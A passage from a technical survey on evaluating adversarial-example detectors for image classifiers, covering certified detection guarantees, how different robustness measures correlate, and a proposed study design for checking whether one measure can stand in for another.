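An operator can't calculate L* for an incoming image, because L* depends on the margin of the original image, which the operator doesn't have. In an experiment, the original is available, but the condition applies to only one altered image, and running the detector already shows whether it flags that image. Meeting the condition doesn't rule out an undetected error elsewhere within the radius. A cert% of 80% therefore doesn't prove that 80% of clean images have no undetected error nearby.

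*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses a definition that does provide such a proof. It concerns patch attacks, in which the attacker changes the pixels in one region of an image. The system has a warning function for use after deployment and a certification function for use beforehand. The certification function certifies a clean image only if every harmful version the attacker could make would trigger a warning. The certified share is the fraction of clean images that meet this condition, and the guarantee for those images covers attacks that nobody has tried.

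### Certifying the classifier and detector together

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, had already combined a classifier and a detector in one certified network. They wanted a detector's performance to be verifiable because direct attacks had broken most detectors. Their network has an extra "abstain" class. For a certified image, every altered version within the radius gets either the correct label or "abstain". The system's score is the share of images without such a proof.

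*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several abstain classes. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of a certified classifier that can't abstain. "Verified error" is the share of images without a proof.

| System | Clean error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Verified error, 16/255 |
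|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| Several, with a stronger verifier | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

At 8/255, adding one abstain class reduced the verified error by 4.8 percentage points and raised the clean error by 5.1. At 16/255, it reduced both errors. The last row uses the same network as the one above it, so its lower verified error comes entirely from better proofs.

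With several abstain classes, the verified error at 16/255 is 62.81%, lower than the clean error of 66.25%. An unaltered image that the system accepts and mislabels can't be verified, so it counts toward both errors. The difference must arise because the clean error also includes rejected clean images, while the verified error counts abstaining as a success and so omits these false alarms. The gap implies that the system rejects at least 3.4% of clean images, and possibly many more.

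### Guarantees against false alarms

A designer could instead guarantee that the detector never flags a clean input. Every flagged input would then be an attack, so the precision would be 100% no matter how rare attacks are. A detector that flags nothing also meets this guarantee, so the designer has to report the detection rate too.

Zhang and colleagues attribute a guarantee of this kind to the Certifiable Taboo Trap. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method, describes guaranteed detection for attacks of certain sizes, measured by the largest change to any pixel, provided that the training and test data come from the same distribution. The two descriptions don't match, and neither fits all of the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured using attacks whose size is given by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, the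 stricter version of the detector flagged 3.0% of clean images and caught 16.6% of PGD attacks at a radius of 0.01. The looser version flagged 6.4% and caught 24.3%. On handwritten digits, both versions caught every attack tested and flagged less than 2% of clean images.

A guarantee for clean inputs is difficult because nothing specifies which clean images users will send, so a designer has to make assumptions about them. For a detection guarantee, the radius defines exactly which altered versions of an image the guarantee must cover.

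### A proof that doesn't set the detection rate

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim the first theoretical guarantees for adversarial detection, although the 2017 method of flagging uncertified inputs already had a guarantee. Their proof is of a different kind and doesn't give a detection rate.

Their detector makes a second version of each image by rounding the pixels to prime numbers. At a resolution of two decimal places, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit determines whether the detector rounds down to 0.37 or up to 0.41. The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images twice, once using the network's hidden activations and once using the rounded pixels. It compares the two groups with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one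 group can be matched to those within the other.

The theory says that this comparison should come out differently for clean and attacked images. For an attacked image, the squared distance is at least

2θ(1 − θ) · max(0, γ − D)²

with high probability. To calculate γ, the neighbours in activation space are split into a near group and a far group, and γ is the gap between them in distance from the image. θ is the share in the far group, and D is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the rounded-pixel space. If D is at least as large as γ, the limit is zero and the theorem says nothing.

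In the paper's illustration, γ is 3.567. If the illustration uses CIFAR-10, the default dataset, D can be smaller than γ only if no two neighbours differ by more than about 0.064 per colour value (root mean square), or about 16 brightness steps. Two photographs usually differ by more than this.

The limit must be positive and must also exceed the largest value expected for clean images. The proof that a simple threshold would then separate the two groups requires the computed distance to be accurate to within a third of the gap. It also relies on assumptions about how the network's activations vary and respond to small changes. Kaul and colleagues say that the results hold only locally, and they give the size of the gap only up to unspecified constants, so an operator can't work out a miss rate for a particular radius.

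The detector they tested also differs from the one in the proof. It uses a support vector machine with six measurements, three of which rely on a global set of reference points that the theory doesn't cover. With only the three local measurements, accuracy on four attacks was between 62.5% and 76.2%. With all six, it was between 97.0% and 98.0%, so most of the practical performance depends on parts the proof doesn't cover.

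Kaul and colleagues therefore still need test-set results. The full detector's accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 kinds of attack and 85.7% on Gaussian blur, which changes the activations and the rounded pixels in similar ways. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% against direct attacks by someone who knew the design but not the secret bits.

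## What correlations between measures say about choosing one

If two measures rank detectors in nearly the same order, a researcher who only needs a ranking can use whichever takes less work to measure. A strong positive correlation is evidence that the rankings are similar, but only for detectors like those in the experiment. A correlation near zero suggests that the measures respond to different properties, so dropping either one loses information. A negative correlation can mean that improving a detector on one measure tends to worsen it on the other. It can also result from measuring the two under different conditions, as in Joosse's experiment, where the test attacks were fifty times the size of the changes the solver checked.

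A correlation between two measures cannot show which one is valid. That requires comparing both with a separate outcome, such as how often attackers succeed with methods invented after the detector was finished.

A correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Suppose three detectors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks, and that 70%, 80% and 90% of images, respectively, have a nearby input that causes an undetected error. The correlation is 1.00, but an operator who used the first figure to estimate the second would be 60 percentage points too low.

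### Measures that agree and measures that don't

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009) made the most thorough comparison of ordinary classification measures in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*. They ran six kinds of classifier 100 times on each of 30 datasets and scored every run with 18 measures. They calculated the correlations between measures separately for each dataset before averaging them, because a dataset's difficulty and number of classes affect each measure differently.

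| Measures | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and kappa (accuracy adjusted for lucky guesses) | 0.98 |
| Accuracy and squared error of the predicted probabilities | 0.88 |
| Accuracy and AUC (four versions) | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Squared error and log loss, another penalty for wrong probabilities | 0.63 |
| Two measures of calibration, or how well probabilities match actual frequencies | 0.29 |

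The AUC never correlated above 0.82 with a measure outside its family, and Ferri and colleagues take this as a reason to report it separately. Similar definitions didn't guarantee a high correlation, since "scored AUC", a variant of the AUC, correlated with the ordinary versions at only about 0.45.

Choosing by accuracy or by kappa gave practically the same results on datasets with classes of similar size, but correlations were much lower on unbalanced datasets. This matters for detectors because researchers often test them on equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, while most inputs in actual use are clean.

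Even the way a measure is implemented can change its correlation with other measures. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2004), in *Data Mining in Metric Space*, compared nine measures and found that those based on probabilities were far from those based on ranking. They also found a strong correlation between squared error and log loss, but Ferri and colleagues did not. Log loss is infinite if a classifier gives the correct class a probability of zero, and Ferri and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have handled this case differently.

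Sometimes a cheap measure does work as a substitute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ranks 500 images by how well they survive AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The ranking from a simpler PGD attack agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.984. (Without ties, Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.)

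The same study shows how a shared cause can produce a high correlation. The images that were hard to defend were largely the same across sixteen normally trained networks, with an average coefficient of 0.82. But a baseline that measured only the difficulty of the unaltered images reached 0.79, so much of the overlap had little to do with attacks. A network whose training had collapsed reached only 0.386, so even a well-established pattern may not hold for an unusual model.

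### How the choice of detectors changes the result

Here are six invented detectors of two types. The verified miss scores are for two radii.

| Detector | Type | Missed attacks | Verified misses, small radius | Verified misses, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | A | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | A | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | B | 40% | 20% | 99% |
| 5 | B | 50% | 30% | 97% |
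| 6 | B | 60% | 40% | 98% |

At the small radius, missed attacks and verified misses correlate at 1.00 within each detector type. Across all six detectors, the correlation is −0.69, because type B misses more attacks but has far fewer verified misses. A researcher who reported only the pooled figure would wrongly conclude that a type A detector with fewer missed attacks tends to have more verified misses.

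At the large radius, the scores rise to or near their maximum. All three type A detectors score 100%, so their correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. For type B, the correlation falls from 1.00 to −0.50, but this reflects differences of one or two percentage points that could easily be chance.

Selecting which detectors to publish can also create a correlation between measures. Suppose researchers build nine detectors and grade each from 1 to 3 on two measures, with every combination of grades occurring once. The correlation is zero. If they publish only the six detectors whose grades add up to at least 4, the correlation among the published ones is −0.50. Few people publish a detector that does badly on everything, so a survey of published detectors could show a trade-off that doesn't exist among all the detectors built.

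### Attacked and certified accuracy on the same networks

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used eight methods to train classifiers without detectors and measured two scores for each. Attacked accuracy is the share of images on which strong attacks failed, and certified accuracy is the share on which a verifier proved that no attack within a given radius could succeed. The true robust accuracy lies between them.

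Six of the methods train networks to make proofs easier. The other two, PGD training and EDAC, train only against attacks. The rank correlations below are new calculations from the published scores.

| Images and radius | Six methods that aid proofs | All eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
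| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.00 | −0.16 |

Adding two networks removes the correlation or makes it slightly negative. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, those two had the highest attacked accuracy, about 72%, but a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier proved nothing about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The networks' true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 72%, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects which networks the verifier can verify. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its match to the training method as well as on the network.

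The two rows for handwritten digits show why attacked and certified accuracy can rank even similar networks differently. In each row, the six certified accuracies span only 0.31 percentage points. At a radius of 0.1, the two measures differ by at most 0.07 points for any network, too little to change the order. At 0.3 they differ by 0.39 to 0.78 points, which is more than the networks differ from each other in certified accuracy. The rank correlation can therefore be low even when both measures are within a point of every network's true score.

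*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared three training methods using the same verifier and the same teacher, a network whose behaviour the new networks learn to copy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255: attacked | CIFAR-10 at 2/255: certified | Tiny-ImageNet: attacked | Tiny-ImageNet: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 68.38% | 65.20% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
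| RSLAD-CERT | 68.27% | 64.36% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| CC-DIST | 69.97% | 59.80% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, since two unrelated rankings of three methods are exact opposites one time in six.

Better evidence comes from eight versions of AD-CERT that differ in how much weight the training puts on making proofs easy. As Melis and colleagues reduced this weight, attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The two measures therefore correlate positively among the versions with heavy weights and negatively among those with light ones, so a researcher could find either correlation by choosing which range of weights to test.

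Mismatched definitions of distance can also distort a comparison. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacked and certified scores at the same numerical radius, but the attacks limit the largest change to any feature while the certificates use Euclidean distance. The attacks can therefore produce inputs well outside the certified region.

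The two scores also have different denominators. The attacked score covers only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while the certified score covers all inputs. A classifier that labelled 80% of inputs correctly and resisted every attack on those would have an attacked score of 100% and a certified score of at most 80%. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and calls the comparison only a consistency check. It attributes the gap of up to 30 percentage points to cautious statistics, but the different denominators could account for part of it.

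### Predicting a detector's verdict from the alteration

Another kind of study correlates properties of individual images with a detector's output. In *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) made 18,062 adversarial images from the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, using ten attacks with 222 settings. They ran two detectors, MagNet and Squeezer, on these images. Squeezer compares a classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image.

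They described each alteration by four distances and eight image-quality measures that engineers normally use to judge distortion from compression and similar processing. They found nothing useful in the Pearson correlations between single measures and the detectors' verdicts. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn nonlinear relationships.

| Information given to the forest | MagNet's verdict predicted | Squeezer's verdict predicted |
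|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| All four distances | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve measures | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The four distances don't capture everything that affects detection. Two of the altered images had almost the same size of change under all four, yet both detectors caught one and missed the other.

The accuracy of about 94% applies to new images from attacks the forest was trained on. Since all the images came from at most 100 originals, many test images probably had near-copies in the training set, made by the same attack with slightly different settings. When Puccetti and colleagues held out one attack at a time, the average accuracy was about 79% for MagNet and 78% for Squeezer. On Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy fell to 40% and 32%, both worse than random guessing.

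This result shows that a measure used as an easier substitute can predict a detector's verdicts very well on known attacks but give misleading predictions on a different one. The study didn't test whether the twelve measures can rank detectors, since it included only two detectors.

### Certified inputs and correct answers

A certified answer can still be wrong, but certified answers may be right more often than others. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), using four networks and 4,800 images of traffic signs. In a typical case, about 90% of images were accepted and classified correctly, and about 8% were accepted but misclassified. Accepting only certified images lowered these shares to about 80% and 2%. This removed about 11% of the correct answers and 75% of the errors, raising accuracy among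 accepted answers from 92% to 98%.

Franco and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, one with ordinary training (92.7% accuracy) and one trained against attacks (90.8%), and the ranking depended on the denominator. When they counted certified images as a share of all images, the ordinary network mostly did better, partly because it classified more images correctly. When they calculated separate shares for the correctly classified and misclassified images, the network trained against attacks did better.

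The paper concludes that accuracy and certified robustness are strongly related, but the relationship comes partly from pooling two kinds of network. Across the four networks, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.60 with AUC, which measures how well certification separates correct from incorrect answers. The two convolutional networks beat the two simpler ones on both measures, but within each pair, the more accurate network had the lower AUC. Four networks are too few to settle whether the two measures are related.

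The relationship also fails on unfamiliar images. Franco and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier's predictions are certifiably stable on inputs far enough from its training data, even though those predictions may be meaningless.

### Later attacks as an outside test

Researchers often support a new measure by showing that it agrees with an established one. *RDI* (2025) presents a robustness measure that rises with attacked accuracy and criticises an older one, ROBY, because its scores for some networks don't fit that pattern. This comparison can't show that RDI is better than attacked accuracy, because attacked accuracy is the standard used to judge both measures. If ROBY had correctly detected a weakness that the attacks missed, that network's score would also have looked like an outlier.

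*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) suggests that two new measures can to some extent replace two older ones, because the new measures rank a set of CIFAR-10 models in the same order as the older ones. This agreement is stronger evidence if the set is larger, since two unrelated rankings match exactly one time in 24 for four models and one time in 40,320 for eight. Even if the match isn't due to chance, it may not hold for other kinds of model.

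One way to test a measure without relying on other measures is to use it to score detectors known to be useless. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) uses random signals in this way to test measures of anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual stretches in a series of readings. Real detectors scored clearly higher than typical random signals on every measure. But on some measures, the best of many random signals scored about as well as the best real detectors. In those cases, the real detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1.00, which left little room for them to score higher than the random signals.

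Attacks invented later are a more direct test. Meyers (2025) concludes in his Umeå University doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance. He bases this on a survey with Löfstedt and Elmroth that tested many attacks and defences. They found that a defence that reduced failures against one attack didn't consistently help against other attacks or at other distances. They also report that most defences do worse against attacks that their designers hadn't tested. They suggest that this is because researchers publish their best results and later attackers have better methods and hardware.

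The survey left out separate detectors, so it supports the general worry but can't show whether a detection rate or a verified score is the better predictor. Its "real-world" performance is also an estimate from laboratory attacks.

Finding a good replacement measure is hard. Meyers and his co-authors propose a failure rate, defined as the number of errors divided by the time taken to classify all the images. A defence that doubled the running time without preventing any errors would halve this rate, but a car whose camera supplies images at a fixed speed would be no safer.

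### Redundant measures and combined scores

Several common detector measures contain the same information. Kaul and colleagues list the true positive rate and recall as "complementary" metrics but also state that they are identical.

Accuracy, precision and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, add nothing new once a reader knows the detection rate D, the false-alarm rate F and the share π of inputs that are attacks. For example,

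accuracy = πD + (1 − π)(1 − F)

F1 = 2πD / (πD + π + (1 − π)F)

A paper that reports all of these has measured two properties of the detector at one threshold. The AUC adds information but can't replace the false-alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of unusual situations for programs that learn by trial and error. Three of the detectors had useful AUCs on some kinds of anomaly but poor average false-alarm rates when the threshold was set for 95% detection. On the simpler anomalies, the same few detectors did best on every measure, so two measures may look redundant only because the test is easy.

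Researchers also need to report verified misses and verified false alarms together. Although the two had a strong negative correlation across Joosse's nine detectors, inferring one from the other would fail for a detector that improved on both, which is what designers hope to build.

Adding the two counts doesn't solve the problem, because by that score none of Joosse's nine detectors beats a program that flags nothing or one that flags everything. The detectors total between 200 and 241 for 200 images, where lower is better. The program that flags nothing totals 200, and the one that flags everything totals between 191 and 200.

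A combined score also depends on weights that may not suit the user. The figures below, from Yun and colleagues, are for one detector tested against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. "Clean accuracy" is the share of clean images that the whole system accepts and labels correctly. The last column is a simple average added here.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Clean accuracy | Average of the two |
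|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 48.8% | 74.4% |

The average is highest at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, raising the rate from 5% to 10% catches about nine more attacks per million inputs and loses about 42,000 correct answers on clean ones. An operator might still accept that trade-off if a missed attack could kill someone, but the average doesn't show it. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) advises starting from the aspects of performance that matter in the application.

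Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed a combined measure that lies in the middle of the others. It is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how a classifier will be used, but designers of attack detectors usually know more about how theirs will be used.

A measure's effective weight in a combined score can change even when its assigned weight stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scores image classifiers on several qualities, including robustness. Switching to AutoAttack to measure robustness reduced the average robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04, close to the minimum. The few models trained to resist attacks then scored so far above the rest on robustness that they took the top five places in the overall ranking. The two robustness measures had a rank correlation of 0.64.

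Averages can hide opposite relationships too. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models' resemblance to human vision with their accuracy under attack. The average resemblance score correlated only weakly with attacked accuracy, but correlations for the individual tests varied widely, and those for tests of human-like behaviour were often negative at the larger attack sizes. *GF-Score* (2026) describes a certified score that takes little compute and ranks classifiers much as a public leaderboard of attack results does. Among 17 CIFAR-10 models, those with better overall scores tend to have larger gaps between the scores for their strongest and weakest classes.

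### A study that could justify a replacement

To show that measured rates can replace verified scores, or the reverse, a researcher would need many more than nine detectors. For a rank correlation, the quantity z used earlier for Joosse's results has a standard error of roughly √(1.06/(n − 3)). If the observed correlation is 0.90, the 95% intervals are:

| Independent detectors | 95% interval |
|---|---|
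| 9 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 33 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

About 33 detectors would be enough to rule out a correlation below 0.8. They have to be different designs on several base classifiers, because retraining one design with new seeds doesn't produce independent detectors. Each design still needs several seeds, because Le and Cao found that certified robustness varied between seeds by more than the improvements much of the literature reports.

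The study could work as follows:

1. Choose detectors small enough for a solver, including some trained on several attacks and some trained on direct attacks. Don't select them by their scores.
2. Fix every detector and threshold. Add three controls: a program that flags nothing, one that flags everything, and one that flags at random.
3. Measure detection, false alarms and both verified scores on the same clean images. Use the same distance and radius for the attacks and the solver, and count the results as shares of the same images.
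4. Repeat this at several radii, including some at which the verified miss scores are spread out rather than close to 0% or 100%.
5. Test the detectors with attacks that played no part in their design or in the earlier scores, including direct attacks by people who haven't seen those scores. Record the share of clean images that each attacker turns into undetected errors.
6. Calculate how well each measure predicts the detectors' order in step 5, both within each type of detector and overall. Give an interval for the difference between the two correlations, and resample whole designs rather than seeds to estimate it.

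A researcher could avoid waiting years for the later attacks by taking detectors published up to 2022, scoring them using only attacks known by then, and using newer attacks for step 5.

The later attacks should include some within the solver's radius and some outside it. Within the radius, no attack can succeed more often than the verified miss score, and the later attacks would show how far that score overstates the danger. Attacks outside the radius, such as larger changes or small rotations, would show whether either measure predicts anything under conditions the researcher didn't test.

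An operator usually deploys one detector, so the study should also report how much worse the detector chosen by each measure performs than the best one available. Suppose later attacks succeed on 30% of images against the detector with the best measured rates, but on 10% against the best available detector. Choosing by measured rates then raises the attack success rate by 20 percentage points, even if the correlation across all the detectors is 0.9. The researcher should decide before step 5 how large an increase would be acceptable, and should compare only detectors whose false-alarm rates the operator could tolerate.
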